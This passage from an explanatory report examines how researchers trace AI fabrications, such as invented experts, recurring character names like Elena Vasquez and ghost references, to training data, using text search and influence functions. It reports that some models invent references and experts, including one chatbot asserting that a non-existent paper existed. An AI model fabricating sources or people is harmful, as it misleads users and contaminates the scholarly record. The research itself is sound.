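| "Miriam Oakhurst" as a full name, plus "tide gauge" | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

Nine documents with all three terms would now be unsurprising. The last row is for a full name that occurs in two documents, as it did in the original example, in flower show results and a school newsletter. If either also mentioned a tide gauge, coincidence would be a poor explanation, even after allowing for long documents.

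The subject term has to be specific. If "engineer" occurs in 200 million documents, there is a 12 per cent chance that at least one of the two documents contains it. The number of searches also matters, because a researcher who checks a thousand invented names can expect about one match as good as the one in the last row by chance.

Even when luck can't explain a match, researchers still need to read the matching document. There might be a real Miriam Oakhurst who works on tide gauges, in which case the model didn't invent her. Or the newsletter might come from a seaside school with a tide gauge and a pupil of that name, which would explain the match without making the newsletter the source of the model's answer.

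The same calculation applies to pairs of fields in a fabricated reference. Finding an author's full name and a distinctive phrase from the title in the same bibliography entry would be much stronger evidence than finding each separately.

### Causes and reworded sources

Ai2's search for a simple sum shows that even an exact match in the training data may not be the cause of a model's answer. Anthropic had studied how its model Claude adds 36 and 59, and had traced the answer to calculations inside the model. GeekWire reports that Ai2 then found the same sum, with its answer, several times in its own training data. Ai2's researchers took this as a sign that a model might be repeating an answer. But a model that has learned to add will answer 95 whether or not its training data contains the sum. Ai2 also searched the training data for its own models, not Claude's.

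Exact search also misses sources that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this on code with changed variable and function names. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contained a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method at ranking the true source near the top. Each changed name broke the match, leaving short fragments that many other documents contained.

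Distorted recall changes references in much the same way. If a model turns "Lindqvist and Moe, 2009" into "Lindqvist and Moen, 2011", the second surname and the year no longer match the original. Text search is therefore weakest for fabrications that have a single original. A researcher can partly get around this by searching for each field separately and looking for documents that contain most of them.

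A missing match is a poor sign that a statement is false. HKUST Library suggests that OLMoTrace can reveal potential hallucinations by showing which parts of a reply have no match in the training text. But most true sentences that a model writes don't appear there either, and nearly every part of an invented description such as "Dr Miriam Oakhurst, a coastal engineer" would have a match.

### Fabrications that become training text

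Fabricated references now appear on the web as if they were real, so a search may find text that a model wrote. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) describes a non-existent paper with 43 citations in Google Scholar. When Google Scholar finds a reference in a bibliography but can't find the work itself, it sometimes creates a record anyway, which can then collect citations. Some publishing platforms also turn references into library links, which lead to what looks like a normal catalogue entry with an option to request the item.

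Tay, a librarian, asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper. It replied that the paper existed and pointed to a page on another journal's website that only cited it. If pages like this enter a later model's training data, an exact match for the fabricated reference will be easy to find. That match might be the source of the later model's answer, but it would not show how the reference first arose.

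Humans make up references too, usually by accident. Some of the papers citing Tay's example are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so a person may have made the original error. Tay warns that these papers come from poor-quality sources and that their dates may be wrong.

Dated snapshots of the web can help establish when a false reference first appeared, because nobody can add pages to them later. Infini-gram's public search site covers C4 (released in 2019) and the Pile (2020). If a false reference is in either one, ChatGPT can't have written it. Absence is weaker evidence, because the Pile has 380 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the training data for OLMo 2. A first appearance in a later snapshot doesn't prove a recent origin either, since crawlers also collect old pages.

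To find out whether a page could have influenced a particular model, a researcher needs the data the model was trained on. A model's stated cutoff date is not a good substitute. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) describes research by Jeffrey Cheng, Marc Marone and others, who found that such dates often don't match the model's knowledge.

Tay has seen no study of whether false references in the training data cause many new fabrications, but doubts that they do because each is too rare to have much effect. This seems right for a one-off typing error. But many real papers have fewer than 43 citations, and a model that can recall some of those could also recall a false reference cited 43 times. Researchers could test this by collecting false references from old snapshots and checking whether models produce them more often than similar references that nobody has printed.

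### Whose training data can outsiders search?

Only a few families of models have public training data. Ai2 offers OLMoTrace for OLMo 2, OLMoE and Olmo 3. Willison mentions two other projects with open data, Stanford's Marin and the Swiss model Apertus. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 2026, describes five more fully open models, but the largest has only 2.7 billion parameters. None of these models is among the most capable, so findings about their fabrications may not hold for the models most people use.

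Developers can publish a model's weights and still keep its training text private, so outsiders can't always search the training text of a model they can download. When the data are open, outsiders can also use them to investigate the model's behaviour. In September 2026, Ai2 described how the company Goodfire had used Ai2's open post-training data and tools to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and then test fixes.

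When a model's training data is closed, outsiders can search an open collection of text instead. Most developers use a lot of the same public web text, so a match shows that the model could have seen the source. A failed search is much weaker evidence, because the model may have learned from books or journals that the open collection lacks.

Researchers can also test whether the model has memorised a real article that they suspect it distorted into a fabricated reference. With web search turned off, they can give the model the article's authors and title and ask for the volume and page numbers. A model is unlikely to guess page numbers such as 1187–1203, so a correct answer suggests that it has memorised the article's citation. This wouldn't prove that the fabrication came from that citation, but it would make it more plausible.

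### Tracing an error to its correction

Some methods described as tracing never search the training data. *HART* (Liang, 2026) presents a system for "hallucination tracing" that classifies the error in a false statement, then searches 34,943 pieces of evidence from Wikipedia and official websites for one that bears on the statement. The system ranked suitable evidence first for 80 per cent of the false statements from a Qwen model and 75 per cent of those from a Mistral model.

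This evidence can correct an error but doesn't show where the error came from, because HART doesn't include information about whether either model trained on these texts or whether the texts affected its answer. The success rates also probably overstate how well the system finds corrections. The collection consists of evidence that annotators had already selected for the dataset's false statements, so the system is never tested on a statement for which nobody has found evidence.

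HART also assigns each error a "mechanism", such as confusing two entities or fabricating content. A language model and human annotators chose these labels from the replies, without examining the models' internal workings. About 84 per cent of the errors are labelled "fabrication heuristic". HART's classifier chose the right mechanism 83 per cent of the time on the validation data, so always choosing "fabrication heuristic" would probably have done about as well.

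*Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tracing an output to training data from tracing it to external data, such as documents that a user or search tool supplied with the request. HART does neither and is closer to automated fact-checking, since the models didn't receive its evidence when they generated their replies.

Fact-checking of this kind works especially poorly for invented people. Encyclopedias don't list people who don't exist, so the closest evidence about Miriam Oakhurst might be an article about tide gauges or the town of Oakhurst. Fact-checking can help more with distorted references. If the system returns the real article by Lindqvist and Moe, researchers can use it to correct the false citation and could then search the training data for it as a possible source of that citation.

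## Invented people who recur across models

Models from several companies keep inventing the same people. Researchers can compare how often a model produces these names with how often they occur in training text, and can check whether the model produces them more or less often from one version to the next. A name that appears only once, such as Miriam Oakhurst, gives researchers almost nothing to count.

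### Elias in the lighthouse

One of these people is Elias Thorne, usually a lighthouse keeper or a clockmaker. 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* (2026) reports that the software engineer Daniel May found on Google Trends that people weren't searching for the name until late 2025. When May asked chatbots such as Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini to "tell me a story", they often began with a lighthouse, a clockmaker or an explorer.

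Hamilton and Mimno measured how common these stories are. They sent five short requests, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each to Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Another language model then extracted the first names, settings and professions from the 20,000 stories. Of these stories, 88.3 per cent contain at least one of the same 11 words. Three of the words are names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven are professions, and the last is "lighthouse", which appears in just over half of the stories.

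Hamilton and Mimno compared these words with 2,700 published novels and with the fiction in Olmo 3's training data. The rates below are per million words:

| Word | The four models' stories | Published novels | Pretraining fiction | Post-training stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
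| mayor | 198 | 28 | 16.1 | 27.4 |

"Elias" is about 900 times as common in the models' stories as in the novels. "Mayor", another of the 11 words, is only seven times as common. Some of the other professions, such as "baker" and "librarian", are ordinary words too, so the figure of 88.3 per cent includes some stories that aren't unusual.

The paper describes the four models as differing little, which is true of the lighthouse but not of the names:

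| Word | Claude | Gemini | GPT | Olmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |

Elias appears mostly in Gemini's stories, Mara in GPT's and Elara in Olmo's. Claude rarely uses any of the three names, but it gave 56 per cent of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

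This matters for tracing because outsiders can search only Olmo's training data. The average rate for "Elias" comes largely from Gemini, so comparing it with Olmo's data mostly compares one model's output with another's training data. In Olmo's own output, "Elias" is 17 times as common as in the post-training stories, and "Elara" is 61 times as common.

### A few thousand stories

Hamilton and Mimno found 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's post-training data, of which only 3,053 contain any of the 11 words. The share rises with each stage of training, from 3.0 per cent in the example answers that the model first learns to imitate, to 8.0 per cent in the preference data and 10.9 per cent in the data for reinforcement learning, which trains the model using rewards. The count includes every story with a mayor or a baker, so fewer than 3,053 stories contain Elias or Elara.

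Hamilton and Mimno conclude that the frequency of the words in the training data can't explain their frequency in the output. They suggest, but didn't test, that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both of which are common in the post-training stories, and that this leaves the lighthouse keeper as a safe choice.

Gizmodo's *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named Elias Thorne* mentions WildChat as a possible shared source. WildChat is a public collection of conversations with a GPT-3.5 chatbot, and several developers have used it for training. Hamilton and Mimno's counts give this idea mixed support. Only 2.6 per cent of the WildChat-derived stories contain one of the words, compared with 20.4 per cent in one set of instruction-following examples. But WildChat supplies so many stories that it still accounts for about half of all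 the stories that contain one.

The percentages for the three stages describe the training text, not what the model wrote after each stage. Hamilton and Mimno didn't sample stories from the pretrained model or retrain any model without the lighthouse stories, so we don't know whether these few thousand stories caused the habit.

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) provides some evidence on the training stages by comparing plots instead of names. An automated method judged which of two stories had a plot more like that of a reference story. When one of the two came from the same model as the reference, the method chose it 80 to 90 per cent of the time for most models. The lowest rate among the ten models, 62.6 per cent, belonged to an Olmo 3 model that had learned from example answers but hadn't yet had preference training. For humans the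 rate was 30.8 per cent. This suggests that preference training makes a model's stories more alike, although much of the sameness is there before it. The pretrained model's stories were too incoherent to include.

### How preference training can amplify a name

A name can dominate a model's output without being common in training text if something in training exaggerates small differences. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that preference training does this because human raters like typical text.

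Preference training usually rewards good answers while penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point. Developers look for the model *π* that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here *r* is the reward for answer *y* to request *x*, *π₀* is the starting model, KL measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. The best possible solution multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

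$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Zhang and colleagues then assume that raters reward two things, the real quality *q* of an answer and how typical its wording is. They measure typicality by the logarithm of the probability that the starting model gives the answer, with a weight *α*:

$$r(x,y)=q(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_0(y\mid x)$$

Inside the exponential, a multiple of a logarithm becomes a power. The solution is now

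$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{q(x,y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

When several answers are equally good, the quality term is the same for all of them, so only the power matters. Names in a story are close to this case, because a story about Elias is no better or worse than the same story about Thomas.

Suppose a model would choose among 96 names. One has a probability of 4 per cent, one has 2 per cent, and the other 94 have 1 per cent each. Raising each probability to a power and rescaling so that they add up to 100 per cent gives:

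| Power *γ* | Name starting at 4% | Name starting at 2% | Each of the other 94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| 2 | 14% | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 39% | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 89% | 2.8% | 0.09% |

At power 3, the first name is 64 times as likely as any of the 94, up from four times. The name that started at 2 per cent becomes slightly more likely at first, then less likely as the first name's share grows. A reader who saw only the model trained at power 5 might assume that the training data were full of one character, when that character had only a small lead.

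To test whether raters favour typical text, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers with matching correctness scores from HelpSteer, a public dataset of human ratings. Raters tended to find the more typical answer in each pair more helpful. The estimated *α* was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which pretrained model was used to measure typicality.

This confirms the direction of the bias, but not that the bias is strong enough to produce an Elias. Zhang and colleagues fitted *α* to the log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If the per-token figure is an average, a weight of 0.57 on it equals a weight of about 0.003 on the total for a 200-token answer. With *β* at 0.1, the power would be only 1.03, and the leading name would rise from 4 per cent to about 4.2 per cent.

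Olmo's stories provide a rough check of the idea that something raises the names to a power, whatever the cause. In the post-training stories, Elara is the most common of the three names, followed by Elias and then Mara. Olmo's own stories have the same order, while the pretraining fiction has the reverse. If the output rates are the post-training rates raised to some power, we can calculate the power from any two names:

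$$\gamma=\frac{\log(6626/893)}{\log(108/52.7)}\approx 2.8$$

for Elara and Elias, and about 2.7 for Elias and Mara. The close agreement is encouraging, but three names are far too few to establish a rule. Hamilton and Mimno also give no training rates for names such as Sarah and Thomas. If these are more common than Elara in the post-training stories, the same rule would predict that Olmo writes about them instead.

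Olmo's preference training may amplify these names for reasons other than human taste. In almost half of its preference pairs, a large model's answer is automatically chosen over a much smaller model's. If the large model wrote about Elara more often than the small one, training on these pairs would make Olmo more likely to write about her too.

Post-training also doesn't always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that some models are more varied than the text they should resemble. When variety does shrink, the model can still retain the alternatives. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to name a US state, the models mostly named a few, such as California and Texas. When they asked for a list of states with probabilities, the average probabilities across Claude 4 Sonnet's lists closely matched how often each state appears in an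 open pretraining collection.

### Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen

Models also tend to reuse certain names for experts, and an invented expert can mislead readers in a way that a lighthouse keeper in a story does not. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, gave models 30 prompts asking for one fictional expert, such as "Invent a fictional neuroscientist for a short story", and 30 asking for two. Some models also got 30 prompts asking for three. They tested nine versions of Claude, several of GPT and one of Gemini.

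Aris Thorne appeared in 93 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's single-expert replies, and alongside Lena Petrova in 37 per cent of its two-expert replies. GPT's most frequent expert was Elara Voss, with a peak of 23 per cent and no regular partner. Elena Vasquez appeared in 66 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4's single-expert replies, and alongside Marcus Chen in 23 per cent of its two-expert replies.

Brzozowski and Chung argue that models have learned whole casts of characters, because the names occur together far more often than chance would predict, but their own figures suggest a weaker link. In Claude Sonnet 4's replies about two experts, Elena Vasquez appeared in 60 per cent and Marcus Chen in 30 per cent. Both appeared in 23 per cent, not much more than the 18 per cent expected if the names were independent. Across all nine versions of Claude, the two names appeared together in about 26 replies,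 compared with about 13 expected. Some of this excess may come from the prompts, since a request for a thriller could make both names more likely.

The rates also change between versions of Claude, listed here in order of release:

| Version | Elena Vasquez, when asked for one expert | Both names, when asked for two |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 66% | 23% |
| Opus 4 | 30% | 20% |
| Opus 4.1 | 16% | 13% |
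| Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 10% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 10% |
| Opus 4.5 | 30% | 3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 23% | 3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 10% | 3% |

The paper's text describes a steady decline from 73 per cent, but its table starts at 66 per cent and shows the name becoming more common again in Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 before falling. Each figure comes from only 30 replies, so a result of 6 per cent is compatible with a true rate from 1 to 22 per cent, and 30 per cent with a true rate from 15 to 49. The fall from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 is too large to be chance, but the rises and falls among the Opus models might be.

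Brzozowski and Chung infer from the decline that Anthropic suppressed the names. They have no other evidence, and the new training data or post-training in a new version could change which names a model uses without anyone intending it. Elena Vasquez was already replacing an earlier default, Elena Rodriguez, in Opus 4, so a name can also decline because another replaces it.

A third-party test cited by Brzozowski and Chung makes it less likely that the name "Marcus Chen" was deliberately suppressed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked 100 times to name a software developer and answered "Marcus Chen" every time, but the same version never used that name in the 30 single-expert replies, which were mostly about scientists. A company trying to remove the name would presumably have noticed it in the answers about software developers too. It seems more likely that the default name depends on the profession,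 and that one set of prompts about researchers shows only part of the pattern.

Researchers with access to a model's probabilities could test for suppression directly. They could give successive versions of the model a sentence ending in "Dr Elena" and compare the probabilities of different surnames. If developers had targeted the full name, the probability of "Vasquez" should have dropped sharply while those of similar surnames stayed about the same.

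### Where the names might come from

Amplification explains how a small lead becomes a large one, but not why a particular name was ahead. In *Who Is Elara Voss?* (2025), the journalist Max Read reports that Amazon had 62 books credited to an author named Elara Voss. Yet Read found nobody by that name in US public records and no such character in any book published before 2023. The earliest example Read found online was a character sketch from August 2023.

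Read discusses two video-game characters as possible sources. *World of Warcraft* has a Lilian Voss, and *Star Wars: The Old Republic* has an Elara Dorne. Fans have written a huge amount about both games. People who examined the internal workings of Google's Gemma model also found links between character names, science fiction, fantasy and a neuron that responds to text about *World of Warcraft*.

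If Elara Voss came from these two characters, she would be a clear example of recombination. But the neuron shows only that the model associates invented names with this kind of text, not that the text supplied "Voss". The games have many other characters, and the theory doesn't explain why models would favour these two. "Elara" also appears only 1.2 times per million words in Olmo's pretraining fiction and about 90 times as often in its post-training stories, so the post-training data is a more likely source of Olmo's habit of using the name, however the name first got there.

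For Gemini's Aris Thorne, Brzozowski and Chung describe a blog post by Guillaume Laforge, who found "Dr. Thorne" 204 times in 26 book descriptions within public science-fiction datasets. That is a high concentration, but 204 mentions are very few among trillions of tokens, and nobody has shown that Gemini gave these descriptions special weight in training. The finding also covers only the surname. If models wrote some of the descriptions, the name may have come from models. Elias and Thorne are both frequent in Gemini's output, so Elias Thorne may simply be a combination of the two.

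The naming expert Laura Wattenberg offers an explanation based on sound. VICE's *This Is the Perfect Baby Name According to AI* quotes her calling Elara "an extremely rare name in the human world", and describes it as soft and full of vowels. A model processes tokens instead of sounds, but it could still learn which kinds of names human authors give to characters in fantasy and science fiction. Hamilton and Mimno's longer list of common names includes Lila, Clara, Maya, Elian and Mira, which fit this account well, but also Marcus and Thomas, which don't. Sound may explain why models favor a group of names, which would be pattern completion, but it doesn't explain why GPT writes about Mara and Gemini about Elias.

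Read also predicted in 2025 that companies would remove Elara Voss from the next generation of models. In Hamilton and Mimno's stories from GPT-5.4-Mini, "Elara" is only about a hundredth as common as "Mara". If "Elara" was once GPT's default name in stories too, "Mara" has replaced it.

### How one model's character got into another

The clearest evidence of a name's origin concerns Elena Rodriguez. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) studied finished models that other researchers had trained further (fine-tuned) on a narrow set of documents. Versions of Claude had written these documents to teach the models false facts about five subjects: cake baking, the approval of a drug, comments in computer code, a vote on abortion in Kansas, and Roman concrete.

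Their method, contrastive decoding diffing, compares a model before and after fine-tuning. Both versions read the same text, and each gives a probability for every possible next token *t*. The method then scores the token by

$$\log s(t)=(1+\lambda)\log p_{\text{after}}(t)-\lambda\log p_{\text{before}}(t)$$

where *λ* sets how strongly to exaggerate the difference. With *λ* = 1, the setting that Brzozowski and colleagues used, the score equals the new probability squared and divided by the old one.

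Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "Elena" at some point in a text from 0.1 to 2 per cent and lowers that of "the" from 12 to 10 per cent. "Elena" is still only a fifth as likely as "the", but its score is 0.02²/0.001 = 0.4, while the score for "the" is 0.1²/0.12 ≈ 0.083. The method therefore makes "Elena" almost five times as likely as "the" to be the next token. It also excludes any token whose new probability is less than a tenth of the highest one. Without this rule, a nearly impossible token could get the highest score just because it was even less likely before fine-tuning.

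Brzozowski and colleagues generated 50 texts from each of 20 fine-tuned models, starting each text with nothing or with a single word such as "The" or "In". The models produced the false facts, often word for word, and also produced Dr. Elena Rodriguez. She appeared as a baking researcher, a drug-committee chair, a technology executive, a political scientist and a materials chemist.

She also appears in the documents that Claude wrote:

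| Subject | Documents that name her | Generated texts that name her |
|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| Code comments | 52.9% | 35.5% |
| Roman concrete | 43.2% | 13.5% |
| Kansas vote | 24.6% | 25.0% |
| Cake baking | 0.5% | 49.0% |

The fine-tuned models were versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen, not Claude. The two models in each pair differ only in the extra training, and the method picks out what that training changed, so the documents are very likely the cause. This comparison is much closer to a removal test than anything available for Elias or Elena Vasquez, although nobody has repeated the fine-tuning with only the name removed.

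Cake baking doesn't fit. Brzozowski and colleagues leave this unexplained, but they suggest that a second Claude model, which had rewritten the original documents before training, might have added the name to versions that their count missed. If so, the counts for the other four subjects could be wrong too.

The figure 47 per cent also appears in the generated texts on three unrelated subjects, so a fabricated statistic can spread between models as the invented names did.

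Developers now train many models partly on text that other models wrote, and a habit can grow stronger as it passes from one model to the next. In the earlier example, amplification at power 3 raised a name from 4 to 39 per cent. If the next model learns from a mixture of one-tenth text by the first model and nine-tenths text with the original frequencies, the name starts at about 7.5 per cent, and amplification at the same power raises it to 81 per cent. The real powers and proportions are unknown, but this process could explain how a name becomes dominant within a few generations of models without being common in human writing.

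### Invented authors with real identifiers

Text with these names is already reaching places where crawlers might collect it. Brzozowski and Chung searched Zenodo, a research repository run by CERN, for two journals that don't exist. They found 1,655 records with real DOIs and apparently invented authors. The records claim publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but the registration agency's own timestamps show that almost all of them date from March and April 2026. (The paper's monthly counts, 991 and 666, add up to slightly more than the total.)

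Elena Vasquez is the most frequent author, with 77 records, although the search didn't use her name. That is still less than 5 per cent of the records, and none of the other leading authors, such as Liam Chen and Sofia Jensen, were among the names the models produced most often in the tests. Eight Italian-sounding names appear exactly 17 times each, which looks more like a program using a fixed list than a model generating new names each time. The name Elena Vasquez suggests that Claude supplied some of the names, but the records don't establish which model wrote the papers.

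On ResearchGate, a networking site for academics, Brzozowski and Chung found a profile with 35 papers and no citations. One, dated October 2024, lists both Aris Thorne and Elena Vasquez as authors. Claude Sonnet 4, the version that produced Vasquez's name most often, came out in May 2025. Either earlier models used the name or the date is wrong, and either makes it harder to date a text by its invented authors, as Brzozowski and Chung hope to do. They also found that surnames associated with Claude, Gemini and GPT all became more common on the site in December 2025, so the rise doesn't follow the release of any one model.

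404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* (2026) describes harm outside academia. After border agents killed a nurse named Alex Pretti, a false rumour about him on Facebook quoted an "executive director Dr. Elena Vasquez", who doesn't exist. Michał Brzozowski, lead author on both studies of expert names, told 404 Media that the names may soon become less useful for identifying which model wrote a text, because they are feeding back into the training data of all models.

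### Which origin fits which name

The evidence favours a learned default in every case, though with very different strength:

| Name | Best-supported origin | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Elias, Mara and Elara in stories | Learned default | Counts from the same models before post-training |
| Elara Voss | Learned default, perhaps built on a recombination of game characters | A test that removes the text about the games |
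| Aris Thorne | Learned default | Access to Gemini's training data, and tests of other versions |
| Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen | Learned default | A comparison with the pretrained model |
| Elena Rodriguez in the fine-tuned models | Learned default, copied from text by Claude | Fine-tuning on the same documents without her name |

Distorted recall has little support here. Nobody has found a real volcano expert or neuroscientist whose record a model might have garbled into Elena Vasquez. Pattern completion probably contributes to every row, because it determines which names are plausible enough for post-training to amplify.

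Both 2026 studies of recurring names used fiction prompts, for which a made-up name is a correct answer. When someone asks for a real expert on tide gauges, the model might use its default name, complete a pattern or recall a real person. Researchers could test these explanations by asking for real experts on hundreds of obscure subjects. If Elena Vasquez kept appearing, her name would be a default for supposedly real experts too, while a new name for every subject, such as Miriam Oakhurst, would be better explained by pattern completion.

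## How influence functions estimate which documents shaped an output

The direct way to measure a document's effect is to retrain the model without that document. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) call this leave-one-out retraining in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*. It takes too much compute to use on a pretraining collection.

Influence functions use calculus to estimate the effect of removing a document from the training data, instead of retraining the model without it. Researchers calculate how the model would respond if the document counted very slightly less in training, then extrapolate in a straight line to the document not counting at all. The technique comes from 1970s statistics, and Koh and Liang introduced it to neural networks in 2017.

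### From a removed document to a formula

The model's weights are *θ*, and its loss on document *z* is *L(z, θ)*, which is high when the model predicts the document badly. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss *J* over all *N* documents.

The formula needs two quantities, the gradient and the Hessian. The gradient, ∇*L*, is a list with one number for each weight, giving how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. The Hessian, *H*, is a table of how each number in the gradient of *J* changes as each weight changes, which measures curvature. Where the curvature is high, a small change in the weights makes the average loss much worse, so the training data tightly constrain those weights.

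Now give one document, *z_m*, a little extra importance *ε*. The best weights shift to *θ(ε)*, and at the new minimum the gradient of the total must be zero:

$$\nabla J(\theta(\varepsilon))+\varepsilon\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta(\varepsilon))=0$$

Differentiating this with respect to *ε*, at *ε* = 0, gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}+\nabla L(z_m,\theta)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z_m,\theta)$$

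Each document already has a share of 1/*N* in the average, so removing one means setting *ε* to −1/*N*. If *f* is the quantity we want to explain, such as the log-probability of an invented name, its predicted change is

$$f(\theta_{\text{without }m})-f(\theta)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta)$$

From right to left, the training gradient gives the document's pull on each weight, the inverse Hessian converts the effect of removing that pull into a shift in the weights, and the query gradient converts that shift into a change in the output. A negative result for an invented name means the name would become less likely without the document. Many papers reverse the sign and report the effect of adding a copy of the document, so supporting documents get positive scores.

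### A case small enough to check

A simple example is a model with a single weight, a constant *c*, fitted to the numbers 1, 2 and 6. The loss on each number *x* is half the squared error, ½(*c* − *x*)², so its gradient is *c* − *x* and the average loss has a curvature of 1. The average loss is lowest when *c* is the mean, 3. The query is the loss at 4. At *c* = 3, this loss is 0.5 and its gradient is −1.

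The gradient for the training point 6 is 3 − 6 = −3. The formula therefore predicts that removing 6 changes the query loss by ⅓ × (−1) × 1 × (−3) = 1. Refitting gives a different answer. The mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5, the loss at 4 becomes 3.125, and the rise is 2.625. The same calculation for the other points gives:

| Point removed | Predicted change in loss | Change after refitting |
|---|---|---|
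| 1 | −0.67 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.33 | −0.375 |
| 6 | +1 | +2.625 |

The estimates have the right signs and order, but the one for the most important point is far too small. Part of the error arises because the formula predicts that *c* will fall from 3 to 2 and treats the query loss as a straight line over that distance, when the loss at 2 has actually risen by 1.5. The rest arises because removing 6 also removes a third of the training loss's curvature, so *c* actually falls to 1.5.

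Both errors almost vanish if each point matters little. With a thousand copies each of 1, 2 and 6, the predicted effect of removing a single 6 is 0.001, and the true effect is 0.001001. But if we remove all the 6s, the predicted effect, which is the sum of their thousand scores, is again 1, and the true effect is still 2.625.

This matters for distorted recall, where a fabricated reference comes mostly from one real record, perhaps in many copies. An influence function may well rank that record first, but its estimate of how much the reference depends on the record can be badly wrong.

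### Approximating the curvature

Language models violate the formula's assumptions. Developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, and many different settings of the weights fit the data equally well, so the Hessian may have no inverse. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues replace the Hessian with a version that never has negative curvature, and add a small constant to the curvature in every direction. The result estimates something narrower than the effect of retraining: how the finished model would change if it were adjusted to fit a document better while its outputs and weights had to stay close to their present values. A document that helped set off a large reorganisation of the model early in training could therefore get a misleading score.

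The Hessian is also enormous. For a model with 52 billion weights, it has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries.

The solution that needs the least compute is to leave out the Hessian and compare the query gradient directly with each document's gradient. Suppose a model has two weights, one controlling citation formatting and the other a particular surname, and the query gradient is (3, 1). An ordinary bibliography has the gradient (4, 0), and a page about the surname has (0, 2). Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives the bibliography a score of 12 and the page a score of 2. But nearly every bibliography depends on the formatting weight, so its curvature might be 100, compared with 1 for the surname weight. Dividing each product by the curvature of its weight changes the scores to 0.12 for the bibliography and 2 for the page. Without the Hessian, a search for the source of an invented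 author may return documents that merely contain citations.

Grosse and colleagues saw something similar in a model with 810 million weights, where the top documents by plain gradient similarity had no noticeable connection to the query. They instead used eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC), which treats the layers of the network as independent. Within each layer, EK-FAC builds the curvature from one small table about the layer's inputs and another about its outputs, then corrects the size of the curvature in each resulting direction. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, and so 4 million weights, the full Hessian has 16 trillion entries, but EK-FAC stores only about 21 million numbers.

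To save more computation, Grosse and colleagues ignored the attention weights, which carry information between positions in the text. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports that ignoring these weights reduced an accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523 for a very small language model.

EK-FAC still needs the gradient of every candidate document, and computing these for a whole pretraining collection takes about as much compute as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues reduced this computation by compressing the query gradients, which let them score documents against many queries in one pass. They also tried scoring only the 10,000 documents that overlapped most with the query in distinctive words. When the query contains a fabrication, this filter may exclude the documents that shaped it. For Miriam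 Oakhurst, the invented tide-gauge expert, it would favour the flower-show results and the school newsletter that contain her name over the thousands of staff pages from which the model learned to write names like hers.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, avoided filtering altogether. Their method, TrackStar, processes the gradient of each passage as follows:

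1. It divides each entry by that entry's typical size during training, so that a few unusually active weights don't dominate.
2. It compresses the result to 65,536 numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves the similarity between gradients.
3. It applies a curvature correction that also plays down whatever the queries have in common, such as the wording of a question template.
4. It scales the result to length 1, so that a long passage doesn't win merely by having a large gradient.

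The score is the similarity between a passage's processed gradient and the query's. The third step could be especially useful for fabricated references because a batch of citation queries would share the citation format but differ in names and titles.

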